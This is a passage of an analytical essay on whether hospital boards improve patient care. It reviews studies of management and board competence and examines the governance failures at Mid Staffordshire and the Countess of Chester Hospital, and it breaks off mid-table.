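A board that improves management helps patients only if better management leads to better care. In *What is the relationship between hospital management practices and quality of care?*, Ward, Phiri and colleagues (2024) reviewed 25 studies from rich and poor countries that tested 111 links between management and quality of care. Better management was associated with significantly better care in 55 tests and worse care in one, with no significant link in the other 55.

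The results depended on what the studies measured. Better management was significantly linked to better clinical quality, such as following treatment guidelines, in 19 of 31 tests, and to better health outcomes, such as fewer deaths, in 17 of 30. It was significantly linked to better patient satisfaction or experience in only 7 of 35. Studies that used the World Management Survey, the interview method behind Tsai and colleagues' scores, found a positive link in 12 of 14 tests.

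One drawback of counting tests in this way is that a small study that missed a real effect counts as much as a large one that found nothing. Tests with a serious risk of bias were also positive more often (61 per cent) than those with a moderate risk (45 per cent). Of the 25 studies, 22 were cross-sectional and only one, in Tanzania, was a randomised trial.

Bloom, Propper and two other economists (2015), whose work the World Management Survey summarises, used a cleverer design to study English public hospitals. Governments rarely close hospitals in closely fought constituencies, so those areas keep more hospitals for reasons largely unrelated to quality. Having one more rival nearby raised the quality of a hospital's management by 0.4 of a standard deviation and the survival rate after emergency heart attacks by 9.7 per cent. Competition may have changed other things besides management,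 so the whole gain in survival cannot be attributed to management. But Tsai and colleagues associate better boards with a change in management about three-quarters as large as the one found here, and the study makes it more believable that a change of that size could matter to patients.

### Whether staff feel able to speak up

Staff who see something going wrong can also link the board to the patient, but only if they report it. *Effective board governance of safe care*, by Mannion, Freeman and colleagues (2016), is the main report of an English research programme that began in 2011, after scandals such as the one at Mid Staffordshire had raised doubts about NHS boards. *Overseeing oversight* describes the programme's two national surveys. The first went to 150 hospital trusts in 2011 and 2012, and 145 replied. In the second, 334 board members, almost exactly half of them executives, rated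 their own board's competence. They came from 95 of the 144 trusts then in existence.

These boards appeared to spend far more time on quality than American boards. About a quarter said they spent more than 60 per cent of their time on quality and safety, and only a fifth said they spent less than 30 per cent.

Mannion, Davies, Jacobs and others analysed the second survey in *Do Hospital Boards matter for better, safer, patient care?* (2017). Members had responded to 65 statements from a questionnaire that American researchers developed for nonprofit boards. The statements cover six kinds of competence:

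- understanding the organisation's values and culture (contextual)
- keeping members well informed (educational)
- working well as a group (interpersonal)
- analysing complex problems (analytical)
- maintaining relations with outside groups and staff (political)
- setting a direction (strategic)

Members rated each statement from one point ("strongly disagree") to four ("strongly agree"). The average board scored about 197 out of 260, or three points a statement, so members mostly agreed with favourable descriptions of their own board.

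The researchers compared these scores with nine questions about errors and safety in the 2012 NHS staff survey, allowing for the size and type of hospital. The table gives the change in the percentage of staff agreeing when a board's score was about one standard deviation higher.

| Staff statement | Average agreeing | Change with a better board score (points) | Margin of error, 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
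| I would feel safe raising a concern | 72% | +1.3 | ±1.1 |
| I am confident the organisation would address it | 55% | +1.4 | ±1.5 |
| The organisation encourages us to report errors | 86% | +0.6 | ±0.9 |
| It treats staff involved in errors fairly | 48% | +1.2 | ±1.6 |
| It acts to prevent errors from happening again | 62% | +1.0 | ±1.5 |
| It keeps reports of errors confidential | 63% | +0.7 | ±1.3 |
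| It tells us about errors that happen | 43% | +0.3 | ±1.8 |
| It tells us what has changed as a result | 42% | +1.0 | ±1.7 |
| It blames or punishes people involved in errors | 13% | −0.6 | ±0.8 |

The 2017 paper reports the first two results as significant, but the second is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Testing nine independent questions at the 5 per cent level gives more than a one-in-three chance of at least one false positive. All nine results are in the hoped-for direction, which supports the study's findings, but the same staff answered every question, so the results are far from nine separate confirmations. The study is also stronger because staff and board members answered different surveys.

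The link with feeling safe is small. In a hospital with 5,000 staff, a board score one standard deviation higher would correspond to about 63 more people who felt safe raising a concern. The contextual dimension was most strongly linked to both of the first two statements. The researchers suggest that a board that understands its organisation's values may support a more open culture, but an open culture could equally well lead board members to think better of themselves.

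### Two readings of a null result

The same paper then compared board scores with 14 measures of safety and care, including deaths, readmissions and infections. No link was significant at the usual 5 per cent level. At 10 per cent, the only significant link was that hospitals whose boards rated themselves higher had more, not fewer, cases of *Clostridium difficile*, a bowel infection that often spreads in hospitals. With 14 measures, chance alone would produce about one or two such results.

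The findings may mean that boards have little effect on patients. Boards are far removed from patient care, and a nurse who feels safe raising a concern may still never raise it, or may raise it with a manager who does nothing. The data offer a little support for this interpretation. Recorded safety incidents were no more common under higher-scoring boards, as they might have been if staff who felt safer had reported more. But the number of recorded incidents would also stay level if more reporting cancelled out a real fall in incidents.

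The other possible explanation is that the study was too small to detect a realistic effect. Suppose better boards help patients only by improving management, and that the correlations between boards and management and between management and patients' outcomes are both 0.3, close to what Tsai and colleagues found for boards and managers. The correlation between boards and patients' outcomes would then be 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. A study would need about 970 hospitals to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. With 95 hospitals, a study has that chance only if the correlation is about 0.28 or more. England had 144 acute trusts, so the sample would have been far too small even if every trust had responded.

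The measure of boards was also weak because members rated themselves. In the Victorian survey described in the previous section, nobody rated their own service below the typical one. If some boards score well because they are good and others because they are complacent, their scores will be only loosely related to what happens on the wards. The researchers mention other possible explanations, including delays before a board's work takes effect and outcome measures that cover too much of the hospital.

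The estimates for deaths slightly favour the second reading. All six measures of mortality were lower where board scores were higher, although the measures overlap and none of the links was statistically significant. A board score one standard deviation higher was associated with a value 1.4 points lower on the main index, where 100 is roughly average. The 95 per cent interval runs from 4.2 points lower to 1.4 points higher, which is equivalent to between 42 fewer and 14 more deaths a year at a hospital with average mortality and 1,000 deaths a year.

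Jiang and colleagues found over a fifth fewer deaths in hospitals with a quality committee. Even at the most favourable end of the English interval, two boards would have to be about five standard deviations apart in competence to produce a difference that large. The English study measured competence rather than whether a board had a committee, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they are another reason to doubt that good boards prevent deaths on that scale.

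### Sixty hours in the boardroom

Jones and colleagues relied less on boards' descriptions of themselves. Between March 2014 and November 2016 they observed two public board meetings at each of 15 English organisations, 60 hours in all. They also conducted 65 interviews with board members at eight of the organisations and read 30 sets of board papers. Twelve of the 15 ran acute hospitals, two provided mental health care and one provided community care.

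The researchers built a rating of what they call maturity in governing for quality improvement. It has eight dimensions, each with one or more questions. Each question comes with descriptions of a low, medium and high answer, and the majority of answers decides the rating. The table compares a board that rated high overall with one that rated low.

| Dimension | What earns a high rating | Organisation 1 | Organisation 5 |
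| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Priority of improvement | Prominent on the agenda, with a committee handling the detail | High | Medium |
| Using data for improvement | Readable data that lead to clear actions | High | Low |
| Knowing current performance | Monthly review and frequent comparison with others | High | Medium |
| Involving staff | Staff help to choose priorities | High | Low |
| Involving patients and the public | The board acts on their concerns | High | Low |
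| A clear, systematic approach | A few well-defined priorities, mostly the organisation's own | High | Medium |
| Balance | Equal attention to effectiveness, safety and patients' experience | High | Low |
| How members question each other | Probing questions, with support and advice | High | Low |

Organisation 1's board treated an ordinary problem as something to learn about. When the board discussed how well the hospital used its operating theatres, the chair asked, "who is good at it, who could we talk to?" Members visited better hospitals and came back with ideas to try. In a discussion of staff engagement, the chair said the organisation did not "do average".

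Organisation 5 was under special measures, the regulator's regime for providers in serious difficulty. As described in the first section, its quality committee had been short of members at three meetings, and the nursing director had little to report from the committee. Its board would still have counted among the better ones in the American surveys, simply for having a quality committee.

At Organisation 7, which also rated low, executives gave the board overly optimistic forecasts. A newly appointed chair objected to one about nursing and told an executive that the board needed "our best realistic thinking". The same executives had presumably been making forecasts before the new chair arrived, which suggests that much can depend on one person's willingness to challenge them.

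### Assurance and improvement in practice

Every board in the study had to satisfy outside bodies, and one member described "drowning in data". The boards differed in how they used the data. Members of low-rated boards worked through long reports, one subject at a time, to check whether the hospital was meeting national targets, such as those for infections and waiting times. High-rated boards also did this checking, known as assurance, but they looked at related figures together, such as staffing levels and patients' experience, decided on an action and later checked whether it had happened. They also set a few priorities of their own.

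A board that seeks only assurance can tell whether the hospital met a target, but it may learn little about why, and it may miss harm in services that have no target. A board focused on improvement could become so enthusiastic about its own projects that it neglects minimum standards. The rating scheme therefore calls for a balance between assurance and improvement.

Only Organisation 1 received a high rating for its use of data, and the other four boards with high overall ratings received a medium.

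The chair of Organisation 2, whose board was also rated highly, told the researchers that a board cannot check every patient's treatment and can rely on its information only if it trusts the people who supply it. High-rated boards also relied on their quality committees for close scrutiny. This is efficient when the committee is good, but if the committee misses something, the board will miss it too, and the meeting will look just as mature to an observer. Some high-rated boards had a partial safeguard in sources that bypassed the usual reports. At one, the chair visited wards unannounced and the chief executive read every letter of complaint.

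### What clinical leaders contribute

The high-rated boards had at least three clinicians, more than the other boards. Their medical and nursing directors also had wider responsibilities, such as serving as director of governance. In meetings, these directors explained why a figure had changed, linked different sets of data and added what they had learned on the wards. For example, a lay director who sees that falls have risen can make better use of that figure if a nursing director adds that two of the affected wards were short of staff.

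All 15 organisations had clinicians on their boards, so having them was not enough for a high rating. On low-rated boards, clinicians spoke mainly about their own departments, and at two of these organisations some spoke so quietly that the chair or members of the public had to ask them to speak up. At Organisation 10, which had a medium-to-high rating, the nursing director talked at length about her closeness to front-line care in a way that discouraged further questions.

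Jones and colleagues cite a study by Veronesi and colleagues that followed English hospitals over time. Its results suggest that clinicians on boards improve performance, and that the link does not exist only because successful hospitals appoint more of them. This is better evidence than a single survey, but clinicians on English boards are often executives, so the finding may not apply to the doctors on American boards.

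The presence of active clinicians is probably the most informative result in the observational study, because it was not one of the eight dimensions. Several of the other findings are partly circular. The researchers rated boards highly for prioritizing improvement and using data well, and then reported that highly rated boards did both. A single researcher assigned the ratings, and Organisation 1 was among three organisations that had helped to define the scale. The team did not observe any private sessions or quality committees, although boards could receive credit for delegating to a committee. Most importantly, the team did not compare the ratings with patient outcomes, so a high rating means only that a board behaved as earlier research and official guidance recommend.

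### What the committee's papers contain

For *Understanding corporate governance of healthcare quality*, Brown (2019) studied eight public hospital organisations in Australia. At each one, she observed a meeting of the board's quality committee and read a year of board and committee papers. She also interviewed 39 people, 15 of them board members. All eight organisations had regular reports on quality, but the reports differed so much that knowing an organisation has them is not very informative.

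The clearest case is a survey of patients' experience. Each of the eight organisations received a report on it in its state's standard format. Five passed the whole report to the board or its committee, and four of those added a summary of the problems and the planned action. Two passed on only one or more numbers that also appeared in their agreements with the state government. At the eighth, none of the report reached either the board or the committee.

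Comparisons with other hospitals were rare, which supports Bismark and colleagues' explanation for overconfidence among Victorian boards. Seven organisations produced a separate incident report. None of these reports compared figures with other hospitals, and only two identified what action to take.

Many dashboards used traffic lights, with red for a figure that missed its target. Interviewees complained that the lights often turned red for no good reason. Random variation can cause this. Suppose a hospital averages 16 falls a month, its target is 16 or fewer, and its care never changes. Falls will still exceed 16 in about 43 per cent of months. Directors will either spend meetings asking what went wrong in those months or learn to ignore the red light.

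A control chart shows how far a figure usually moves by chance. For counts like monthly falls, the standard deviation is about the square root of the average, so an average of 16 gives a standard deviation of about 4. The customary limits are three standard deviations either side of the average, or 4 and 28. An unchanged hospital would exceed 28 falls in only about two months in a thousand, so 30 falls in a month deserve an explanation and 19 probably do not. Three of the seven incident reports had such limits on some of their graphs. The limits are a poor guide to rare events, because a small surgical unit can have several avoidable deaths before its count exceeds the upper limit.

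Brown also found that only three of the eight organisations had specific, measurable quality priorities. The others had aims such as improving the quality of patient care, which were too vague for a board to tell if it had failed to meet them. One chief executive said that the organisation was "just presenting what has historically been presented" and had never discussed what else the board might want.

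### Attempts to improve boards

Jones and colleagues did their fieldwork as part of an evaluation of iQUASER, a programme to develop boards' ability to lead quality improvement. Six of the 15 organisations they studied took part in the programme. The researchers matched each of these with a similar organisation that did not, and added three others with different regulatory ratings as benchmarks.

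Their 2017 paper does not report whether iQUASER changed the boards, but its ratings allow a crude comparison. If low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, with half-points for ratings in between, the six participating boards average 2.25 and the six boards matched with them average 2.17. Each group has two boards with a high rating. The low-rated Organisation 5 was a participant.

This is weak evidence against the programme. Each organisation has a single rating, based on observations from both 2014 and 2015–16, so a board that began badly and improved would get much the same rating as one that was mediocre throughout. Six organisations are also too few to show any but a very large effect. But the figures give no reason to think that taking part made a large difference.

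Other support for training boards is even weaker. In the excerpts printed in Relias Media's *Better leadership management leads to better quality*, Tsai and colleagues say that training for boards or managers "might be useful" at struggling hospitals, but their study did not test it. The three intervention studies in Ward and colleagues' review aimed to improve the management of hospitals and clinics, for example in supplying medicines, and did not target boards specifically.

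Peggy Crabtree, a consultant and former hospital executive, told Relias Media about a hospital whose board she had helped educate. A year later, its chief nursing officer reported better results and several awards, and gave the board much of the credit. The story may be true, but hospitals that ask for such help are often already trying to improve in other ways, and consultants hear less often from clients whose results stayed the same.

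## Mid Staffordshire, 2005 to 2009

Between 2005 and early 2009, many patients at Stafford Hospital in the English Midlands received appalling basic care. Meanwhile, the board of the NHS trust that ran the hospital cut staff and won foundation trust status, which gave more independence to trusts the government considered successful. *Independent Inquiry into care provided by Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (Francis, 2010) describes the care and the board's part in it, using evidence from 113 witnesses and written accounts from hundreds of patients and relatives. *Report of the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry* (Francis, 2013) covers the outside bodies that failed to notice the poor care. Robert Francis, a barrister, chaired both inquiries.

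Most complaints concerned ordinary nursing rather than botched operations. In 22 of the 33 cases Francis heard about in person, patients waited far too long for help with the toilet or lay in soiled sheets. Some families took the sheets home to wash. Staff left meals out of reach and later took them away untouched. A process measure such as aspirin on arrival would have missed nearly all of this.

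### Savings and promotion

Toni Brisby became the board's part-time chair in October 2004. The strategic health authority, which managed the NHS in the region, had told her that the trust was failing. Her own list of its problems included uncontrolled finances, little supervision of staff and no identifiable measures of clinical quality. The board responded by replacing the chief executive, and Martin Yeates took over in September 2005.

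The non-executive directors included two accountants, a contracts manager and a former director of public health. One of the accountants, Roger Carder, recalled being told on a training course that the job took two and a half days a month and did not include interfering in how executives ran the hospital. Official guidance similarly assigned strategy to the board and operations to managers. It also made directors responsible for patients' safety, but the Stafford board was stricter about staying out of operations than about overseeing safety.

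In 2006 the trust had to save £10 million, and the board agreed to cut staff. Several directors said they had asked whether this was safe. Jan Harry, the executive responsible for nursing standards, assured them that it was, and one non-executive understood that most of the lost posts would be back-room jobs. Francis found little sign that anyone had challenged these assurances, and he judged the trust's risk assessment superficial. Harry's successor, Helen Moss, arrived in December 2006 and saw at once that staffing needed a review. Her review took until March 2008. It showed that the trust had already been short of nurses when it made the cuts, but the board still chose to fund the extra posts in stages.

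Over the same period the trust merged its wards into large "floors". On the medical floor, healthcare assistants came to outnumber qualified nurses, and one senior sister was responsible for 78 beds. Francis found no minutes showing that the board had discussed this change in staffing.

Brisby saw the application for foundation trust status as a way to repair the trust's management, because outsiders would test its systems. When Francis asked her whether the process had largely ignored the quality of care, she agreed. She said it covered finance and governance, and that good governance was supposed to show how the services were doing. A hospital can pass a test of its committees while its patients go without food, although a trust that cannot check its own care does need a system for checking it. Monitor, the regulator of foundation trusts, granted the new status in February 2008.

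### Complaints

Patients and relatives complained throughout the period. The trust often replied with an action plan, then received a similar complaint about a problem that carrying out the plan would have prevented. The chief executive signed the replies, and Francis found it hard to see how he could have read the complaints without recognising a wider failure.

The board saw only totals and broad themes from complaints. A committee chaired by a non-executive had once reviewed complaints, but Brisby ended it because most were about operational detail. She also argued that directors who read one or two letters could get a biased picture, and that high-level figures should reveal any recurring problem. Her concern about bias is reasonable, but whether figures reveal a recurring problem depends on what they count. If the board learns only that nursing drew 12 complaints in each of two quarters,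 it cannot tell whether those are 24 separate lapses or the same lapse 24 times on one ward.

The non-executives said the figures were uninformative, but nobody had improved them by the time Brisby left in March 2009. As at Allegheny, the board learned most from people who bypassed its managers, and here the details came from a campaign. Julie Bailey, whose mother had died in the hospital, wrote to a local newspaper in December 2007 and later led a group called Cure the NHS. Its members eventually described their experiences at a meeting of the trust's governors. Carder told Francis that until then he had had "absolutely no idea what was happening". He also began asking to see the five worst complaints, probably after that meeting.

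### Reports from staff

Staff could file incident reports, but many believed that managers discouraged them from blaming short staffing, and staff seldom heard what came of their reports. Several deaths that led to inquests should have been entered in the system for serious incidents but never were. The only likely routes for nursing and medical concerns to reach the board were the nursing director and the medical director. Both medical directors of the period took the job reluctantly and did it part-time alongside their clinical work.

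Two reports from whistleblowers should have been pursued further. In 2005 staff complained about Ward 3, and the trust brought in an outside investigator. In August she reported that staff did not always keep patients clean or change their dressings, that no one seemed to be in charge of nursing, and that the death rate had risen. She blamed weak governance across the trust and suggested that a board member take responsibility for preventing pressure sores. Brisby received a copy and expected managers and senior clinicians to deal with it. She did not expect the board to discuss it, because it concerned "operational issues at ward level". Francis concluded that nobody took effective action.

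In October 2007 a nurse in the accident and emergency department (A&E) reported pressure to falsify records, saying that a senior sister had told staff to lie about a breach of the four-hour target. The NHS expected hospitals to deal with A&E patients within that time. Other staff told investigators that altering the times was routine. The trust suspended two sisters and later returned them to the department. The matron said they were brought back because performance against the target had slipped without them, but the chief operating officer denied this. The board often discussed A&E performance, but Francis found no evidence that it ever discussed the nurse's allegation, so it may have been relying on figures that staff had falsified.

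### Outside reviews

The board gave more weight to favourable reviews than to unfavourable ones. In 2002 the Commission for Health Improvement, then the national inspectorate, had reported that the trust lacked effective clinical governance, but Brisby did not know the report existed. In October 2007 the inspectorate's successor, the Healthcare Commission, rated the trust "good to fair", and directors later cited such ratings when people raised concerns. *Hospital board oversight of quality and safety* (Millar, Freeman and Mannion, 2015) describes this rating as a self-assessment. If so, the board was partly reassured by what its own managers had told the regulator.

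The Healthcare Commission investigated the trust's emergency care between March and October 2008 and interviewed more than 300 people. The directors could not overlook its damning report, published in March 2009. They most often responded that the report was unfair because it gave too little credit for recent progress.

### A high death rate and the coding defence

The commission had started its investigation because of the trust's mortality figures. A hospital standardised mortality ratio is the ratio of actual to expected deaths described in the first section, calculated for a whole hospital and multiplied by 100. Brian Jarman, whose unit at Imperial College London calculated the ratios, gave Francis the figures below. The combined ratio for the three years is recalculated from the deaths because the printed one appears to be a misprint.

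| Year | Deaths | Expected deaths | Ratio | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2003/04 | 841 | 668 | 126 | 118–135 |
| 2004/05 | 882 | 766 | 115 | 108–123 |
| 2005/06 | 878 | 707 | 124 | 116–133 |
| 2006/07 | 870 | 683 | 127 | 119–136 |
| 2007/08 | 947 | 813 | 116 | 109–124 |
| 2005/06 to 2007/08 | 2,695 | 2,203 | 122 | 118–127 |

In April 2007 a published hospital guide gave the trust a ratio of 127. The board certainly saw this warning. The non-executives asked for an explanation, and the executives told them the cause was probably coding.

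Coding turns a patient's record into data. At Stafford, doctors or nurses ticked a diagnosis on a form and clerks converted it into a standard code. In the invented example in the first section, recording patients as sicker lowered a hospital's ratio. If a clerk instead leaves out illnesses, for example by recording a man's pneumonia but not his heart failure and diabetes, the ratio rises because the formula gives a lower number of expected deaths.

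This suspicion was reasonable. Jarman said that hospitals attribute more than half of his unit's mortality alerts to data problems, and that they are sometimes right. A review of the trust's records found that about a quarter of patients had the wrong code. Researchers at the University of Birmingham also argued that differences in coding made the ratios unsafe for comparing hospitals. Jarman rejected their argument and pointed out that the strategic health authority had paid for the study and that two of the trust's staff sat on the study's steering group.

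But coding errors could explain the whole gap only if they were very large and nearly all in one direction. In 2006/07 the trust had 870 deaths against 683 expected. Better coding would have had to add 187 expected deaths, or 27 per cent, to bring the ratio down to 100. If a quarter of patients had the wrong code and were otherwise typical, they accounted for about 171 of the expected deaths, and correcting their records would have had to more than double that number.

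The Healthcare Commission also compared the simple percentages of emergency patients who died, which depend far less on coding. In 2006/07, 3.5 per cent of those aged 18 to 74 died at Mid Staffordshire, compared with 2.3 per cent nationally. Among those aged 75 and over, the figures were 16.2 and 12.3 per cent. These differences make it hard to blame coding errors for the high mortality at Mid Staffordshire, though raw rates do not prove that care was poor.

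The more serious mistake was to treat coding as a reason to worry less, since a board with poor data may not know whether patients are dying needlessly. A hospital can correct its codes and examine its care at the same time, for instance by having doctors from elsewhere read the notes of patients who died. In July 2007 the trust set up a group to review deaths, but Francis found no evidence that it had identified the problem. Two independent experts he consulted, David Shahian and Sharon-Lise Normand, added that a trust's leaders are responsible for keeping accurate records in any case.

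### How many deaths?

When the commission published its report, newspapers wrote that poor care had caused between 400 and 1,200 "excess" deaths. The report contains no such figure. The commission had removed an estimate of 800 from a draft because it feared readers would misunderstand the number.

Nobody has fully explained where the range came from. Newspapers also reported that emergency death rates were 27 to 45 per cent higher than expected, and the hospital had about 1,000 emergency deaths a year. Over three years, this implies an excess of about 640 to 930 deaths (3,000 × 0.27 ÷ 1.27 and 3,000 × 0.45 ÷ 1.45). Shahian and Normand thought that the published range reflected the statistical margin of error, which would widen these limits. Jarman's figures for the same three years, which were not limited to emergencies, give an excess of 492, with a margin from 391 to 595, so the estimate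 depends heavily on the method.

None of these figures measures how many people died because of poor care, either. The expected number of deaths is based on English hospitals generally, where some deaths are also avoidable, so a hospital with a ratio of exactly 100 may still be losing patients it could have saved. Conversely, part of the excess may come from bad coding or from illness that the formula doesn't capture. The margin of error doesn't account for these problems because it allows only for chance. A ratio also cannot identify which patients would have lived with better care.

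Cure the NHS asked Francis to examine every death. He refused because there were so many, because there had often been no post-mortem, and because in many cases nobody could tell whether poor nursing had contributed. He concluded that it was unsafe to infer any number of avoidable deaths from the statistics, but that they had warranted a serious investigation of the care. That seems right. One of the hospital's consultants held much the same view. He or she accepted that there had been unnecessary deaths but objected to the published range.

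The number has remained in use anyway. Full Fact's *First, do no harm* (2013), published on the day of the second report, still referred to failings that "resulted in up to 1200 deaths". Directors could also dispute the number. Gerry Hindley, the vice-chair, was deeply offended by the suggestion that he and his colleagues had stood by while one patient a day died needlessly, and he called the true figure the crux of the affair. For many families the figure was not the central issue, because their relatives had suffered whether or not they died as a result.

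### Bristol and the outside bodies

English boards became responsible for clinical quality largely because of an earlier scandal. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, too many babies died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, and colleagues' warnings achieved little for years. A public inquiry chaired by Ian Kennedy reported in 2001. The scandal led to reforms, some of which came before his report. They created a national inspectorate and the doctrine of clinical governance, under which a hospital's board, and not only its doctors, must answer for the quality of care. Guidance issued in 2003, which Francis quotes, told directors that only the board could carry this responsibility in full. In 2009 ministers cited the inspectorate as a reason not to hold a public inquiry into Stafford, since there had been no inspectorate at the time of the Bristol deaths.

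By then many organisations oversaw Stafford. The strategic health authority and the Department of Health had scrutinised its application for foundation trust status. Monitor had assessed it, the Healthcare Commission had found it largely compliant with national standards, and the body that insured the NHS against negligence claims had rated its risk management. The primary care trust, a local NHS body, bought its services, and councillors had committees to examine those services. Francis found that these organisations shared too little of what they knew and assumed that monitoring or intervening was someone else's job.

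This worked badly. Between August and October 2007, the Healthcare Commission issued alerts about deaths among the trust's patients who had diabetes or epilepsy or were having surgery on the aorta. Monitor made the trust a foundation trust in February 2008, and the commission began its investigation the next month.

Each body also had a reason to think someone else had covered quality. Monitor's process concentrated on finance and governance, so it relied on the trust's systems to detect bad care. The board had applied partly so that outsiders would test those systems. The strategic health authority encouraged the application, although it was also supposed to watch the trust's performance.

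Adding overseers helps much less when they depend on the same information. Suppose five bodies each have an even chance of spotting a failing hospital. If they look independently, all five will miss it about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). If all five rely on the same report from the hospital's managers, and that report has an even chance of being misleading, they will all miss it half the time. At Stafford, the independent evidence came from death statistics and patients' families.

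### What changed after 2013

Monitor's chair asked Brisby to leave in March 2009. Yeates stepped aside, and the board commissioned a report on his conduct from Peter Garland, a retired health official. Garland found no evidence that anyone had deliberately misled the board, but said its clinical information had been inadequate and that finance and targets had filled far more of its agenda. He also found grounds for disciplinary proceedings, but the board negotiated Yeates's departure to avoid the cost and delay. Francis objected that neither Brisby nor Yeates had faced a fair public judgement of the kind a doctor would face, and recommended an independent body with the power to discipline directors.

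In February 2013 Francis announced another 290 recommendations in *Press Statement*. The government did not adopt them all, but three changes directly affected boards. From late 2014 a legal duty of candour required trusts to tell patients or their families, and apologise, when care had seriously harmed the patient. Trusts also had to make sure their directors were "fit and proper" people. The Care Quality Commission, which had replaced the Healthcare Commission in 2009, began sending larger teams of specialist inspectors and publishing ratings from "outstanding" to "inadequate".

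The effects of these reforms are hard to measure because they applied to every trust at about the same time, leaving no comparison group. The test of directors' fitness has the weakest record. Tom Kark, a barrister who reviewed it for the government, concluded in 2019 that it neither ensured directors were fit nor stopped unsuitable ones from moving to another trust. In July 2025, 15 years after Francis proposed a disciplinary body, ministers were still only promising a law to bar senior managers who silence whistleblowers.

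Tougher inspection did not last. Penny Dash, a doctor and health policy adviser who reviewed the Care Quality Commission for the government in 2024, found that it was carrying out fewer than half as many inspections as before the pandemic and had lost much of its credibility. In a wider review of patient safety in 2025, she concluded that the NHS had put considerable resources into safety over the previous decade for relatively small improvements. She also found too many organisations with overlapping roles, much as Francis had in 2013.

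The duty of candour at least gives injured patients a right they previously lacked. Its use to boards is limited because it applies only once staff recognise that an incident has caused serious harm, and much of the neglect at Stafford never appeared in an incident report. All three reforms were in force by 2015, when doctors at the Countess of Chester Hospital began raising the concerns described in the next section.

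Some researchers doubt that more checking is the answer. Millar and colleagues interviewed ten people involved in English patient safety policy and argue that boards need relationships of trust with staff and patients, as well as informal knowledge to compare with their official figures. The argument for informal knowledge is easier to accept, since Stafford's board lacked this most, but the argument for trust needs more care because the non-executives had trusted what their executives told them about staffing and coding.

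This difficulty persists even when boards have better figures. For *Decentring patient safety governance*, Freeman, Mannion and colleagues observed the boards of four foundation trusts. One was a renowned teaching hospital whose directors received detailed safety data at every meeting. A non-executive there had seen *C. difficile* infections increase and trusted that the problem was being handled, but worried that the board had no data to confirm this and no plan to deal with the increase. Colleagues on the board said that non-executives could speak freely there.

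## The Countess of Chester Hospital, 2015 to 2017

Between June 2015 and June 2016, an unusual number of babies collapsed and died on the neonatal unit of the Countess of Chester Hospital in north-west England. The unit's consultants came to suspect a nurse, Lucy Letby. The hospital's executives commissioned a series of reviews and did not ask the police to investigate until May 2017.

Lady Justice Thirlwall led a public inquiry into the hospital's response. Parliament received her final report, the Thirlwall Inquiry's *The Report*, on 15 September 2026. According to a law firm's summary, Mondaq's *The Thirlwall Report*, she found that the board did not routinely receive information about neonatal deaths in 2015/16, which she called a failing of governance. She also found that senior managers' concern for the hospital's reputation contributed to the long delay in contacting the police.

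Her criticism centres on chief executive Tony Chambers, medical director Ian Harvey and nursing director Alison Kelly. Ham (2026), in *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report*, notes that she criticised them for obstructing a police investigation, but objects that she left out the board's role. The minutes of the board's private meetings, which the inquiry published, partly support this objection. The executives controlled most of what the other directors heard, but by July 2016 those directors knew enough to insist on more information.

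Juries convicted Letby of murdering seven babies and trying to kill seven more, and she is serving 15 whole-life terms. Channel 4 News' *How Lucy Letby's hospital could have prevented some baby deaths* reports that she has twice failed to get permission to appeal. Her new lawyers, citing nearly 30 outside experts, have applied to the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send a case back to the Court of Appeal. Thirlwall did not re-examine Letby's guilt, and Letby's barrister says the inquiry therefore started from a false premise. The directors' conduct can still be judged on what they knew at the time, because they did not know why the babies had died.

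### A year without figures

From 2010 the unit usually had one to three deaths a year, but it had eight in the second half of 2015 and five in the first half of 2016. These figures come from the Countess of Chester Hospital's minutes of its 14 July 2016 board meeting, *Extra-ordinary Board of Directors (Private)* (2016).

The hospital's reporting failed at several points before the figures could reach the board. According to Mondaq's summary, *Thirlwall Inquiry Report*, staff left sudden deteriorations unrecorded and graded deaths as less serious than they were. The hospital's risk register had no entry on the deaths until July 2016, and the risk to reputation was then scored above the risk to patients. Although the duty of candour was already in force, parents learned from the press that more babies were dying.

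According to Thirlwall, the first real suspicions of Letby arose after Baby I died in October 2015. (The inquiry identified the babies by letter.) Chambers told the inquiry that he first heard of the doctors' concerns on 29 June 2016 (BBC, 2024), five days after the last death for which a jury convicted Letby.

Chambers later told the board that he could not rule out a "statistical blip". A rough calculation makes that unlikely. If the unit normally expected three deaths a year, the top of its usual range, and each death was independent, the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for rare events, predicts 13 or more deaths in about one year in 60,000. Across 200 such units, chance would produce a year like this about once in three centuries. If a busier unit with sicker babies doubled the expected number to six, the probability would still be under 1 per cent. Two of the babies were triplets,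 whose deaths may not be independent, so the true probability may be higher. Even so, the directors had good reason to look for a cause, though they could not tell from the numbers alone whether it was illness, infection, poor care or deliberate harm.

Thirlwall recommended that by 31 March 2027 boards should be monitoring every death of a baby or child. With such monitoring, the Chester board would have seen eight deaths by the end of 2015. She concluded that if managers had moved Letby off the ward after Baby I died, they would have prevented two deaths and attacks on five other babies. Acting on an abnormal insulin result from an earlier baby would have prevented more.

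By her account, the most harmful failure happened before the board first discussed the deaths. The directors' later decisions mainly affected how long the families waited for an investigation, how the hospital treated the doctors and whether Letby returned to the unit.

### The meeting of 14 July 2016

By mid-July the hospital had decided to stop admitting babies who needed intensive care. The chair, Sir Duncan Nichol, and three non-executives met the executives to consider what else to do. Steve Brearey, the consultant who led the unit, and Ravi Jayaram, another consultant, also attended. The chair of the board's quality committee sent apologies for this meeting and for the next one described here.

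Harvey presented data showing that the unit normally had 14 cots but had at times used as many as 19, that more of its babies weighed under two kilograms, and that staffing often fell short of the national standard. He also said that one of the unit's most highly trained staff appeared especially often on the rota around the time babies deteriorated.

No neonatal specialist had helped to prepare his data, which the consultants had first seen the day before. Brearey told the board that neither staffing nor the severity of the babies' illnesses could account for the deaths. Chester met the nursing standard about 50 per cent of the time, against a national average of 64 per cent, but the unit at Warrington met it only 20 per cent of the time and had had one death. Jayaram said that some of the babies had been stable, had collapsed for no apparent reason and had not responded to correct treatment.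 He asked the secretary not to minute his next remarks, so the record omits what may have been his fullest explanation of his suspicions.

The table gives the non-executives' main questions at this meeting and at two later ones.

| Meeting | Question | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 July 2016 | Why is it not appropriate to involve the police? (Wilkie) | Brearey described the staff's discomfort about the nurse but gave no direct answer |
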